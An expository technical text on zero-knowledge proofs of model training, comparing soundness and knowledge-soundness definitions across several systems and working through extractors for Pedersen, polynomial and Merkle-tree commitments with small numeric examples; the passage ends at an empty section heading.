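For a fixed training algorithm and fixed sets of admissible datasets and seeds, the statement "some dataset and seed give w" is false exactly when the weights w are unreachable. If all weights are reachable, as in linear regression with unrestricted labels or under the copying program, no such statement is false, so soundness excludes nothing. If most but not all are reachable, soundness excludes only the unreachable ones and doesn't stop a prover whose weights are reachable. If few are reachable, as when a large public model is adapted using a small dataset, soundness excludes most weights that came from somewhere else, provided that the commitments don't make every statement true by themselves.

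Yet the case that worried the regulator is never excluded. If the lender ran the approved algorithm on the purchased file, the resulting weights are reachable from that file.

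## How the first definitions tied the proof to committed data

To rule out the purchased file, the regulator has to ask about a specific dataset. In 2023, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, included this requirement in a definition. The paper introduced the term zkPoT and, according to Melissaris and colleagues, gave the first rigorous security definitions for such proofs.

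### A game with the data already fixed

In their definition the learning algorithm C is public. It takes the data and the random choices of the run, and returns model = C(data, rand). A proof of training consists of three further algorithms:

- σ = Commit(data, rand) produces a commitment to the data and the random choices.
- (model, σ', π) = Prove(data, rand) produces the model, a commitment σ' to it, and a proof π.
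- b = Verify(σ, σ', π) produces 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection.

σ includes the random choices, so the lender can't change the seed after publishing σ. It can still try ten thousand seeds beforehand and commit to the one it likes best, so Garg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could generate the randomness. Melissaris and colleagues report that Tan, Gascón and colleagues demonstrated an attack in 2025 in which a dishonest prover chooses the training randomness to bias the model without being detected.

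Zero knowledge requires that a simulator, given neither the data nor the model, can produce a triple (σ, σ', π) that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. Commit must therefore use its own randomness, which the notation omits. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the data and the seed could recompute σ and check the guess.

The definition of soundness is a game. Someone runs Commit on data and rand to get σ. An efficient adversary receives the same data and rand, and outputs a model of its own, model\*, with a commitment σ'\* and a proof π\*. It wins if

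Verify(σ, σ'\*, π\*) = 1 and model\* ≠ C(data, rand)

The scheme is sound if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability, whatever the data and rand.

No working scheme can satisfy this definition as written, because Verify never receives model\*. The adversary can run Prove honestly and output the resulting σ' and π with any other model. The verifier accepts and the models differ, so the adversary always wins. Garg and colleagues evidently mean σ'\* to be a commitment to model\*. The game works if the adversary must also supply the randomness that opens σ'\* to model\*.

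This game has no extractor. The informal claim begins "The prover possesses a model", but the formal version only compares two models. The comparison is still useful when the data is fixed in advance. C returns a single model for given data and rand, so it no longer matters how many other datasets lead to the same weights. Garg and colleagues remark that one can even think of the dataset as an input common to both parties.

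Suppose a credit bureau already holds the lender's repayment records. The bureau computes the commitment σ from them, publishes σ, and gives the lender the opening. If the lender then trains on the purchased file, the resulting model differs from C(data, rand), and the lender cannot get it accepted. The regulator has to trust the bureau to have committed to the right records, but it doesn't have to trust the lender.

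### When the trainer makes the commitment

More often there is no bureau, and the lender makes σ itself. Garg and colleagues explicitly assume a commitment "honestly generated by the trainer", which here means only that the lender ran Commit on some dataset. The game covers every possible dataset, including one the lender invented, and in that case the lender can only get the model that C produces from the invented data. The game doesn't cover a σ that the lender obtained in another way, such as by picking a string at random, because the adversary never chooses σ.

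Garg and colleagues discuss this gap for fine-tuning, where a large existing network, the foundation model, turns raw inputs into features and the trainer fits a small model to those features. The regulator may want to know that the committed features came from the foundation model. One remedy is for the party running the foundation model to sign the commitment. If the trainer makes the commitment, that party can sign the features instead, and the trainer then proves that it *knows* valid signatures on the committed data.

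The word "knows" is essential here because in common signature schemes every message has a valid signature, whether or not the signer ever produced it, so a proof that one exists would be worthless. The security argument in *ZKPROV* (2025), a system for proving which dataset a language model is linked to, addresses this with an extractor. If a dishonest prover gets a proof accepted for a dataset description that the authority never signed, the extractor recovers the description and its signature from the prover. That pair is a forgery, which the security of the signature scheme rules out. The theorem assumes only that HyperNova, the underlying proof system, is computationally sound, but the argument also requires HyperNova's extractor.

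Garg and colleagues left the signatures out of their protocol because signatures require much less computation than proving the training. For logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB of data, the prover needed roughly an hour for checks on the data and 518 seconds for the part that depends on the model. Ordinary training took about a second. The whole proof was smaller than 350 MB, less than a tenth of the size of the dataset.

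### Contradictory claims about one commitment

A trainer who makes its own commitment brings back the difficulty that Pedersen commitments can open to any message. The group from Schnorr's proof, the powers of 2 modulo 23, is enough to show how bad this is. Take g = 2 and h = 3, and commit to a number m between 0 and 10 as 2^m · 3^r. Then

2^4 · 3^2 = 16 · 9 = 144 ≡ 6 (mod 23)

2^5 · 3^6 ≡ 9 · 16 = 144 ≡ 6 (mod 23)

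So the commitment 6 opens to 4 with randomness 2, and to 5 with randomness 6. Suppose the lender publishes 6, then claims on Monday that it can be opened to an even number and on Tuesday that it can be opened to an odd number. Both claims are true, so a sound proof system may accept both.

The regulator's questions have the same form. The lender might first prove that c_D has an opening to a dataset from which the approved algorithm produces the committed weights, and later that c_D has an opening to a dataset with no ethnicity column. Soundness doesn't require the two datasets to be the same.

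Hashing the data instead changes little. Suppose the lender hashes a 1 GB dataset together with 32 random bytes to get a 32-byte c_D, and hashes the weights with another 32 random bytes to get a 32-byte c_w. There are 2^512 possible pairs (c_D, c_w). For any one seed, there are 2^8,000,000,512 combinations of dataset and random bytes, so a pair has 2^8,000,000,000 witnesses on average. Unless the training hardly depends on its data, a hash that behaves like a random function gives practically every pair a witness, so the statement would still be true if the lender picked both strings at random.

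### Extracting the data, then comparing

Knowledge soundness and binding together remove the contradiction. To see why, suppose the lender publishes c_D and gets both proofs accepted, the one about training and the one about the ethnicity column.

1. The extractor for the training proof recovers D, s, w, r_D and r_w, where Com(D; r_D) = c_D and Train(D, s) = w.
2. The extractor for the second proof recovers D' and r', where Com(D'; r') = c_D and D' has no column for ethnicity.
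3. If D and D' differ, running the two extractors one after the other yields two openings of c_D to different messages. Both extractors are efficient, so together they break the binding property, which can happen only with negligible probability.
4. Except with that probability, D = D'. The dataset from which the algorithm produces w is therefore the one without the ethnicity column.

If the lender simply opens c_D for an auditor, the second extractor is unnecessary, because the auditor already has D' and r'.

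The numbers from the toy group show what step 3 would involve. Suppose the extractors returned (4, 2) and (5, 6). Write 3 as 2^a. Since both openings give the same commitment,

4 + 2a ≡ 5 + 6a (mod 11)

so 4a ≡ 10 and a = 8. Indeed, 2^8 = 256 leaves 3 modulo 23. A lender that could answer both ways would have given away the discrete logarithm of h, which nobody can compute in a group of realistic size.

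Both extractors have to start from the lender's state just after it published c_D, or they might work on different commitments. But a dishonest lender may succeed after some commitments and never after others. Suppose it gets both proofs accepted in a tenth of all attempts. Then in at least one attempt in twenty, it publishes a c_D after which it succeeds with probability at least 5%, and the extractors work from the states just after these commitments. If there were fewer such attempts, they would contribute less than 5% to the overall success rate and all the others at most 5%, for a total below a tenth.

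The same reasoning is the natural way to prove a scheme sound in the game of Garg and colleagues, even though the game has no extractor. Suppose the adversary gets a wrong model\* accepted, and we extract data', rand' and model' from its proof. If data' and rand' differ from the honest party's committed values, σ has two openings. If they are the same, then model' = C(data, rand), which differs from model\*, so σ'\* has two openings. Extraction is necessary here because a perfectly hiding σ also opens to the purchased file, even if the credit bureau computed σ honestly.

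The comparison can only be as precise as the commitment's binding property. Garg and colleagues use a *list* polynomial commitment. A polynomial commitment fixes a polynomial, whose values can encode data, and later lets the committer prove what those values are. The list version ties the committer to a short list of polynomials, and each accepted set of values must agree with one of them. If the commitment is opened twice, this definition alone guarantees only that both datasets are on the list. Something else, such as an honest committer, must determine which dataset was committed.

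How the commitment's parameters are chosen also matters. If the lender had chosen h by computing 2^8, it would know the exponent 8 and could open the commitment 6 to any number m with r = 7 · (9 − m) modulo 11. For m = 0 this gives r = 8, and 3^8 leaves a remainder of 6. The bases therefore have to be generated so that nobody knows their discrete logarithms with respect to one another.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) applies the argument to certificates that a committed model has some required property. After the developer commits to a model, the auditor draws a fresh audit dataset, and the developer proves that the model passes the audit. A model without the property passes with at most a small probability over the choice of audit data. But a developer that could open its commitment to different models might choose one to suit each audit dataset. The security proof therefore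 extracts a candidate model, rewinds, draws new audit data and tests the model again. If the developer uses a different model after the rewind, it breaks the binding property of the commitment.

### What the extractor hands over

Extraction establishes that the lender has a dataset from which the algorithm produces the weights, but not that the records describe real borrowers. In linear regression, where a forger can construct labels to fit any target weights, the lender could invent a suitable dataset, commit to it and give an honest proof. The extractor would then correctly return the invented dataset, because it is a valid witness.

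The argument also does not establish when the lender chose the data. A lender that found D after fixing w knows D just as well as one that started with D. If c_D carries a date earlier than the end of training, that date is separate evidence that does not come from the proof.

The extracted witness also satisfies only the relation the proof system checks, which may be looser than the training algorithm. Proof systems usually calculate modulo a large prime, and Melissaris and colleagues show how a dishonest prover can exploit the wrap-around. To prove that z is x divided by y, rounded down, the prover supplies a remainder r smaller than y and shows that x = z · y + r. Modulo 23, dividing 7 by 3 should give z = 2 and r = 1. But z = 10 and r = 0 also pass, because 3 · 10 = 30 ≡ 7. If the prover used these values, an extractor would return z = 10.

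They prevent this by also limiting z to at most p/y, which is 7 in this example. A similar wrap-around can reverse the result of a comparison, so the prover could get a decision tree accepted even though one of its splits is not the best available. They also prove that a model passes their checks if and only if their training procedure outputs that model from the data.

### From soundness to knowledge soundness

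The systems that followed Garg and colleagues mostly let the trainer make the commitments, but not all of them require knowledge soundness. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gave a proof for neural networks with 10 million weights. The prover might be an AI company and the verifier a government agency, and both agree beforehand on the network's structure and the training procedure. The prover makes Pedersen commitments to its data and to many intermediate values of the computation. The paper describes the proofs as complete and sound. But a Pedersen commitment can open to any value, so any relation between the committed values holds for some choice of openings. Soundness is therefore informative only if one can also extract the openings.

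*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes *ZkAudit*, a system that explicitly requires a proof of knowledge. The trainer publishes a commitment to each example, and a public source of random bits then fixes the order in which training uses the examples. The trainer proves each step of gradient descent with a ZK-SNARK, a short proof that needs no interaction. Users can then request audits, and the trainer proves that each audit's result is correct for the same data and weights.

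In the main text, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues explain knowledge soundness as the inability to prove incorrect executions, which is closer to ordinary soundness. Their appendix gives the proper condition. For every efficient adversary there must be an efficient extractor, and the probability that the adversary gets a statement accepted while the extractor fails to output a valid witness must be negligible. The extractor may depend on the adversary, whereas Bellare and Goldreich's definition required a single extractor to work for every prover.

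To extend the property from one step to the whole run, they add up the failure probabilities of the T steps, and T times a negligible quantity is still negligible. The weights that the extractor recovers as the output of one step must also match those it recovers as the input of the next, which the sum alone does not show. The comparison argument, applied at each point where two steps meet, shows that they match. It relies on Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' assumption that the trainer cannot find two sets of weights with the same hash.

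Their concrete estimate contains a slip. They write the remaining security as λ/(D + 4T) bits, where λ is the security of each hash and proof and D is here the number of examples. For a million steps, this division would turn 128 bits into a tiny fraction of one bit. Adding up D + 4T failure probabilities multiplies the risk by D + 4T, so the formula should subtract log₂(D + 4T) from λ. If D + 4T is at most five million, 128 bits become about 106. Their example then does subtract, allowing about 25 bits for a run of millions of steps.

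Honest commitment would be hard to assume for a system such as Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The prover commits to the new weights after every training step, and the next step starts from that commitment. So even if a bureau had committed to the data, the prover would still have made most of the commitments in the chain.

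### Security through an ideal intermediary

Melissaris and colleagues define security differently, using an imaginary intermediary that is perfectly trustworthy. The prover gives it a secret, here the data and the model. The intermediary stores the secret and tells the verifier only that it has received something. Later the prover can name a statement x. If the stored secret is a valid witness for x, the intermediary confirms x to the verifier. Otherwise it ignores the request.

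A real protocol is secure if, for any attack on it, a simulator can achieve the same effect in the imaginary world. When the prover is dishonest, the simulator has to give the intermediary a secret on the prover's behalf, and it can only get this secret from the prover. The definition therefore requires extraction when the prover commits, before any proof. It also requires binding, because the intermediary never replaces what it has stored, so the lender's two proofs would be about the same dataset.

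Their protocol gets close to this ideal with commitments that depend on a secret held by the verifier. The verifier holds two numbers, K and Δ, and the prover holds its value x and M = K + x · Δ. Modulo 23, with x = 4, K = 5 and Δ = 9, the prover's M is 41, or 18. To change x to 5, the prover would have to present 18 + 9 = 27, or 4, which it can only guess because it doesn't know Δ. Modulo a large prime, a guess almost never succeeds. The drawback is that only this verifier can check the proof.

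Melissaris and colleagues state a theorem that the protocol realises the intermediary if two of the protocol's components are ideal. One of these components distributes the matching secret numbers. In the security proof, the simulator simulates that component, so it has the prover's numbers and can compute x directly, without rewinding.

In the imaginary world, only the prover commits. Melissaris and colleagues mention that in practice the data may belong to someone else. The regulator then still has to check, outside this definition, that the commitment in the proof is the one the data's owner published.

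The table compares these definitions with that of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a recent system for large language models.

| Work | Who makes the commitments | Guarantee | Assumption or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | An honest party for data and randomness, the prover for the model | Soundness | Efficient provers |
| Sun and colleagues | The prover | Soundness | Discrete logarithms are hard to compute |
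| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The trainer | Knowledge soundness | Random oracle model, SNARKs with an extractor |
| Melissaris and colleagues | The prover | Knowledge soundness, through simulation | Two ideal components |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The trainer, for the weights | Soundness | Efficient provers |

### A promise that soundness doesn't keep

The relation in *zkLLMPoT* concerns evaluation. Its public part contains the model's architecture, an objective such as a loss, a set of evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value v. The witness contains the weights, the intermediate results of the computation and, when the claim compares two states of the model, an earlier checkpoint. The formal condition is ordinary soundness against efficient provers. According to the paper's explanation, this condition stops a trainer from using weights other than the committed ones, departing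 from the declared architecture or objective, or claiming a value that the committed weights don't attain.

That conclusion doesn't follow if the commitment can open to other weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss on the public evaluation text is (w − 5)². The trainer has the weight 4 and commits to it with randomness 2, which gives the commitment 6 from the toy group. The true loss is 1, but the trainer claims 0. The statement to be proved is then that some opening of 6 has loss 0, which is true because 6 also opens to 5 with randomness 6. The statement is therefore in the language, so the formal condition doesn't require the verifier to reject it.

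The promise about the architecture fails for the same reason. The trainer could obtain v from a different architecture and claim that it came from the declared one. Soundness rules this out only if no weights attain v under the declared architecture, for example if v is a negative squared loss.

With knowledge soundness, all three promises hold. The extractor recovers weights that open the commitment and attain v under the declared architecture and objective, and binding ensures that these are the same weights as in any other use of the commitment. A trainer that knows only the opening to 4 can't get the loss of 0 accepted, because the extractor would then recover the opening to 5, and the two openings would reveal the discrete logarithm.

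*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the same gap in its account of soundness. It says that if a proof is accepted, "there exist witnesses", meaning batches, intermediate results and optimiser states that satisfy the training equations within the allowed tolerances. It then concludes that a trainer who uses a forbidden example, skips an update or exceeds a quota for some kind of data will fail the check, unless the trainer breaks the binding of the commitment or the soundness of the proof system. But the public record of the dataset is a short digest, and permissible batches that fit it almost certainly exist whatever data the trainer used, so showing that the trainer's own batches were permissible requires a way to extract them.

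## Recovering gigabytes of data and weights from one short proof

A dataset and the weights trained on it take up far more space than a proof about them. In the proof by Garg and colleagues for 4 GB of data, the largest part is 196 MB and depends on both the data and the model. That is about 750 bytes per record, while each record takes up 16,384 bytes (1,024 numbers of 16 bytes each). Later proofs are much shorter. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, produces a 1.63 MB proof for an image network with 10 million weights, regardless of the size of the dataset or the length of training. At four bytes each, the weights alone take up 40 MB, about 25 times the size of the proof.

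Extraction would be easy if the proofs were longer. Garg and colleagues start from a technique called MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover simulates a group of computers that carry out the training together. They use 512 simulated computers, each with a share of the data, and the verifier inspects about 64 of them. The prover packs 64 data values into each polynomial of degree about 128, and a share is one point on that polynomial. In the basic technique, the verifier sees everything the inspected computers held or received. Their 64 points reveal nothing about the data, but 129 points determine the polynomial. An extractor that resets the prover and inspects three random groups gets about 169 different shares on average, which is enough to compute the data.

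The drawback is that 64 computers together hold about 8 GB of shares, because the protocol shares the data twice, by rows and by columns. Garg and colleagues therefore left the data shares out of the proof. The prover commits to polynomials that encode the shares and gives short proofs that the inspected computers used them correctly. This made the proof much smaller than the data, but the extractor must recover the data from the polynomial commitments.

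### What has to be extracted

The lender's witness consists of D, s, w, r_D and r_w. Training in the proved relation is deterministic, so an extractor that has D and s can compute w and the weights after every intermediate step. The witness omits the intermediate weights, which would take up 4 TB for a run of 100,000 steps on a network with 10 million weights. The extractor cannot compute r_D and r_w this way because the lender chose them at random, but they are usually only a few dozen bytes long.

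A short seed is enough only if the relation derives all the random choices from it. Garg and colleagues round numbers at random during training, so that 1.1 becomes 1 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise. The committed randomness includes a mask for each rounding. The proof shows that each mask lies in the permitted range but not that the masks came from a common seed, so the extractor has to recover them one by one. With batches of 1,024 records, one pass over the data uses 524,288 masks.

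The security proof may have to extract even values that follow from D and s. Sun and colleagues use networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For every layer and training step, the prover commits to the absolute values and signs of the function's inputs. Anyone with D and s can recompute these values, so they need not be in the witness. But the commitments are Pedersen commitments, so the security proof has to extract the values to show that the prover used the right ones.

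### Why the proof alone is not enough

Suppose an extractor receives only the two commitments, at 32 bytes each, and a proof of 1.63 MB. This input is 13,040,512 bits long, so the extractor can return at most 2^13,040,512 different datasets. There are about 2^1,200,000,000 datasets of 150 MB, the size of CIFAR-10, so the extractor is almost certain to fail on a dataset of random bits. Real images can be compressed, but zero knowledge implies that the extractor should fail on them too, because the regulator could also run any efficient algorithm that reads the data off the proof.

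The extractor has to return the data the honest lender used. A valid witness with a different dataset, together with the lender's own data, would give two openings of c_D and break the binding property.

Security proofs often give the extractor a *trapdoor*, a secret behind the system's public parameters that nobody has in real use. A trapdoor chosen before the data contains no information about the data, so the counting argument still applies. But some trapdoors would make extraction meaningless. In the toy group, anyone who knows that 3 = 2^8 can open the commitment 6, with bases 2 and 3, to any number. An extractor with that exponent could make up a dataset, train on it, and open the lender's two commitments to that dataset and the resulting weights. This witness would be valid, but it would establish nothing about what the lender knows, because the extractor never had to run the lender's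 prover.

The missing gigabytes must therefore come from the prover, unless the proof is made longer. The extractor can collect more answers from the prover, watch its calculations, or examine its program.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Two well-known results limit short non-interactive arguments. In 2011, Gentry and Wichs proved that a black-box reduction from a *falsifiable* assumption cannot establish the *adaptive* soundness of such arguments. Their theorem applies to arguments for all of NP, the class of statements whose witnesses are easy to check, when the proof is much shorter than the statement and witness. It concerns ordinary soundness and involves no extractor. Soundness is adaptive if it holds even when the prover chooses the false statement after seeing the public parameters. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can tell when someone has broken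 it, as with the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. A black-box reduction is an algorithm that breaks the assumption by querying any successful cheating prover, without examining its program.

The argument starts from true and false statements that no efficient algorithm can distinguish. Because proofs are short, a cheating prover with unlimited computing power can attach proofs to false statements so that the pairs look like true statements with honest proofs. The reduction must break the assumption when it queries this prover. If we replace the prover with an efficient program that generates true statements with their witnesses and proves them honestly, the reduction cannot distinguish the two, so it still breaks the assumption. The reduction and the program together run efficiently, so the assumption was already false. With long proofs, the construction of the cheating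 prover fails, because a matching fake proof becomes harder to find as the number of possible proofs grows.

The theorem does not cover interactive arguments, or security proofs that treat a hash function as a random oracle. Alagic, Dachman-Soled and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Black-Box Separations*, point out that recent constructions avoid the barrier by achieving a weaker but still meaningful form of adaptive soundness. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, extended the barrier to non-adaptive soundness, where the prover commits to a false statement before it sees the public parameters. Their result applies when those parameters are shorter than the witness, which is desirable when the witness contains gigabytes of data. For arguments that a prover can keep extending as a computation goes on, they also rule out uniform polynomial-time reductions,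 assuming that learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, is sub-exponentially hard.

In a 2023 paper, Campanelli and colleagues considered a single extractor that works for every prover but receives only the statement, the proof and a trapdoor. If proofs have n bits, someone who generates the parameters together with the trapdoor can find a witness by running the extractor on all 2^n possible proofs. So if every method of finding a witness takes at least 2^k steps, the proof needs roughly k bits. They also showed that, under mild further assumptions, short arguments with this kind of extractor cannot exist for all of NP, even in the non-adaptive setting.

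The bound on proof length is weak for the lender's statement. With Pedersen commitments in a group of about 2^256 elements, one can compute the discrete logarithm of h in about 2^128 steps and then open both commitments to any values. The minimum proof length the bound gives is therefore no more than about 128 bits, which a proof of 1.63 MB easily exceeds. The counting argument is much stronger, since the binding property forces the extractor to return the lender's own dataset. Neither argument restricts an extractor that can rewind the prover or read its hash queries.

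Some proof systems rely on the assumption that an extractor exists. This extractor depends on the prover's program, as the definition used by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allows. The assumption is not falsifiable, and it usually comes without a method for building the extractor or a useful bound on its running time.

### A tree of answers

Rewinding works for long secrets too, but the extractor needs many more answers than the two in Schnorr's proof. Many short proofs about long vectors repeatedly cut the vector in half. Suppose the lender has committed to a vector a with left half a_L and right half a_R:

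C = g_L^(a_L) · g_R^(a_R)

Here g_L and g_R are lists of bases, and the notation means that each base is raised to the matching entry and the results are multiplied. The prover sends two group elements with the halves swapped, L = g_R^(a_L) and R = g_L^(a_R). The verifier replies with a random number x. Both sides then continue with a commitment to a vector half as long:

a' = a_L + x · a_R

C' = L · C^x · R^(x²)

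The new bases are g_L^x · g_R, and multiplying out the exponents shows that C' commits to a' under them. A vector of 2^23 = 8,388,608 weights shrinks to a single number after 23 rounds, and the prover sends that number at the end. The 46 group elements L and R take 1,472 bytes at 32 bytes each.

To see how the extractor reverses one round, take the vector (4, 7) and count modulo 11. For the challenges 1, 2 and 3, the answers 4 + 7x are 0, 7 and 3. The extractor cannot assume that the prover computed L and R correctly, so it has to eliminate both. It uses the multipliers 3, 4 and 4, which satisfy

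3 + 4 + 4 ≡ 0, 3·1 + 4·2 + 4·3 ≡ 1, 3·1² + 4·2² + 4·3² ≡ 0 (mod 11)

Raising the three equations for C' to these powers and multiplying them cancels L and R and leaves C. The exponents of C are then

a_L = 3·1·0 + 4·2·7 + 4·3·3 = 92 ≡ 4

a_R = 3·0 + 4·7 + 4·3 = 40 ≡ 7

With 23 rounds, each of the three answers is a long vector, which the extractor obtains from three answers in the following round, and so on. The complete tree has 3^23, or about 9.4 × 10^10, accepted conversations, roughly 11,000 for every weight. Some versions of the protocol need four challenges per round, which raises the total to 4^23 = 2^46, or about 7 × 10^13. If a prover took an hour for each conversation, extraction with three challenges per round would take more than ten million years. This is still efficient under the definition of knowledge soundness, because for n weights the number of conversations is about n^1.58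 with three challenges and n² with four, both polynomial in n.

The extracted vector is unique, assuming only that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The challenges must also come from a large enough set. Because three answers are required, a cheating prover can prepare for two challenges in each round. Over 23 rounds, its chance of passing without knowing the vector is therefore at most 46/q, where q is the number of possible challenges. For q = 2^31, a convenient size for fast arithmetic, that is about 2^-25.

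Running several copies of the protocol in parallel reduces this error. For interactive protocols in general, earlier work had shown only that t copies reduce a knowledge error of κ to κ^t + ν, for any non-negligible ν, which leaves a non-negligible error. *Parallel Repetition of (k_1, ..., k_μ)-Special-Sound Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* proved that the error falls to κ^t for protocols whose extractor needs a fixed number of answers in each round, such as the halving protocol. The proof replaces the prover's success probability with a finer measure of when extraction is possible. With q = 2^31, five copies then have an error of about 2^-127.

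### Solving for the coefficients

Many newer systems use polynomial commitments, where a proof reveals the committed polynomial's value at a random point chosen by the verifier, along with evidence that the value fits the commitment. A polynomial with N coefficients is determined by its values at N different points. So the extractor lets the prover publish the commitment, resets the prover to that moment N times, requests the value at a different point each time, and solves for the coefficients.

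Using the same two numbers, let f(X) = 4 + 7X modulo 11, where 4 is the data and 7 is a coefficient the prover chose at random to hide it. The verifier asks for f(1) and gets 0, which reveals nothing about the data, because every possible data value gives 0 for some choice of the coefficient. The extractor also gets f(2) = 7. Subtracting f(1) from f(2) gives the coefficient, 7, and subtracting the coefficient from f(1) gives the data, 0 − 7 ≡ 4. Garg and colleagues hide their data in the same way, adding enough randomness to each polynomial for the number of points the verifier sees. An extractor that collects enough points solves for both the randomness and the data.

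For 2^23 weights, this takes about 8.4 million accepted answers, some 11,000 times fewer than a tree with three challenges per round. The 4 GB dataset would take 2^28, or about 268 million, if a single polynomial held everything. Sun and colleagues use a commitment that needs even fewer. It arranges the values in a square table and commits to each row separately, so its size grows with the square root of the number of values. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 can hold their 10 million weights, and the commitments to its rows take about 130 KB. To prove an evaluation, the prover works with a random mixture of the rows. The extractor can solve for all the rows once it has 4,096 independent mixtures. If the prover hides each mixture with a random mask, as in Schnorr's proof, the extractor needs two answers to recover each mixture, or 8,192 in all.

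This works only if the commitment binds the prover to a single polynomial, not just to a single value at each point. Any N values fit some polynomial with N coefficients, so the extractor always gets a solution, but a dishonest prover might give values that fit different polynomials depending on which N points the extractor uses. Each commitment scheme needs its own security proof that nobody can do this without breaking an assumption. For the row commitments, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard is enough.

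### Reading the hash queries

Commitments built from hash functions allow extraction without rewinding. The prover evaluates its polynomial at more points than the polynomial has coefficients and lists the values in a table. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one, the root, is the commitment. To reveal an entry, the prover sends it along with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root.

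In the random oracle model, the only way to learn a hash value is to query the oracle. The extractor runs the prover once, records its queries, and works backwards from the root:

1. Find the query whose answer was the root. Its input is the pair of hashes one level below.
2. Find the queries that produced those two hashes, and continue down to the table entries. Mark an entry as missing if no query leads to it.
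3. Find the polynomial that agrees with the table in enough places, and read off the data.

The earlier line 4 + 7X has the values 0, 7, 3 and 10 at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the prover changed one entry, the extractor might find 0, 7, 5 and 10 instead. Two different lines have at most one point in common, so only 4 + 7X agrees with three of these entries, and the extractor returns its coefficients, 4 and 7.

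A prover who leaves out or falsifies more of the table risks detection, because the verifier checks random entries. Garg and colleagues use a table twice as long as the polynomial and have the verifier check 95 entries. A prover that has no valid answer for a quarter of the entries passes with probability (3/4)^95, or about 10^-12. They also make the prover solve a hashing puzzle, which takes about a million attempts, for each new set of entries.

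The extractor runs the prover only once, and its own work grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries and the size of the table. It fails if two different queries gave the same hash, because the branch to follow is then ambiguous. For t queries and 256-bit hashes, the probability of this is at most about t²/2^256. The drawback is the reliance on the random oracle model, since real hash functions are ordinary programs that a prover can compute without querying an oracle.

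### When several datasets fit one commitment

If too many entries are wrong, the table may fit more than one polynomial. For example, if the entries are 0, 7, 5 and 8, the line 4 + 7X agrees with the first two and the line 7 + 3X with the last two. Each of the six pairs of entries lies on a different line, so a verifier who accepts agreement in half the table has accepted a commitment to six datasets.

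Garg and colleagues accept this kind of ambiguity because it makes the proof smaller. For a table of double length, only one polynomial can agree with more than three quarters of the entries. To limit the chance of accepting any worse table to 2^-95, the verifier would have to check 229 places. Their verifier checks 95, and they state a security level of 115 bits, counting one bit for each place and 20 for the puzzle. That count holds only if a bad table has at most an even chance of passing each check, so it has to be wrong in about half its places. The best proven bounds for such tables give about half a bit per place, or 67 bits in total with the puzzle included.

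Their list commitments therefore let the lender use different polynomials from the list in different openings. Their protocol has one polynomial for each of the 1,024 features, so if every list had only two entries, the definition alone would allow 2^1,024 different datasets.

One remedy is to prove everything in a single opening. If the lender proves the training and the absence of an ethnicity column with the same revealed values, one polynomial from each list has to account for both. This doesn't help with questions that come up later. The lender could also prove that the table is close enough to a polynomial for the choice to be unique, but this requires extra checks.

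A method with less overhead is to fix one more value. After the lender publishes the commitment, the regulator picks a random point z outside the table, and the lender states the value v of its polynomial there. In the example, the six lines have the values 6, 0, 10, 7, 1 and 3 at z = 5, so stating any one of them selects a single line. Two different polynomials with 2^18 coefficients agree at fewer than 2^18 points. A list of 1,000 entries has about 2^19 pairs, so in a field of 2^128 elements the probability that any pair has the same value at z is at most about 2^-91. For 1,024 such lists together, it is at most 2^-81. The lender and the regulator keep z and the stated values with the commitment, and every later opening must confirm them. The values take 16 bytes per polynomial, or 16 KB for the whole dataset, and one more random coefficient in each polynomial keeps them from revealing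 anything.

If an honest bureau computes the commitment itself, that also removes the ambiguity, because the bureau's table contains no errors. The lender could then prove claims only about the polynomial that agrees with every entry.

### Group elements that come with their exponents

Extraction is equally direct for commitments made of group elements in the algebraic group model. When a prover in this model outputs a group element, it must also output exponents showing how it built that element from those it received. If the public parameters are the bases 2 and 3 modulo 23 and the lender publishes 6, it must also output a pair such as (4, 2), because 2^4 · 3^2 ≡ 6. The extractor reads off the message 4 and the randomness 2.

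With 2^28 bases, one for every number in the 4 GB dataset, the commitment is still a single group element of perhaps 32 bytes, but the model requires the prover to output 2^28 exponents with it, which come to 8 GB at 32 bytes each. The extractor reads the data from these exponents, which are output only in the model, so it needs just one run. The model assumes much of what one would like to prove, which is that a prover cannot produce a useful commitment without having the numbers it commits to. It also excludes some things that real programs can do, such as hashing a string to a group element for which nobody knows the exponents.

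The rule has a gap when the lender has seen other people's commitments. Suppose the credit bureau has published the commitment 6, and the lender multiplies it by 2 to get 12. If the bureau's number was 4, then 12 is a commitment to 5, since 2^5 · 3^2 ≡ 12. The lender can explain 12 as "6 times 2", which satisfies the rule but doesn't reveal the bureau's number. The extractor then has to get the rest from the proof, where the lender must do something that requires knowing the opening.

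### Encrypting the witness

The lender could also attach an encryption of D, s, r_D and r_w to the proof, and prove that the ciphertext contains the same values as the commitments. The extractor generates the public key, so it has the matching secret key and can decrypt. This takes one run and needs only standard assumptions about encryption, with no idealised hash function or group. In real use, nobody must hold the secret key, because whoever did could read the data of every lender that used the system. Someone therefore has to generate the public key in a way that makes it credible that nobody has the secret key.

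The drawback of this method is the length of the ciphertext, which must be about 4 GB to determine 4 GB of arbitrary data. The prover must also prove that it encrypted all the data correctly. Leaving out the weights helps only if they are a large part of the witness. The method is more attractive when the secret part of the data is small. For example, if a developer trains on a selection from a public collection of 100 million documents, one bit per document describes the selection, and the ciphertext is about 12.5 MB long.

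### What a slow extractor costs

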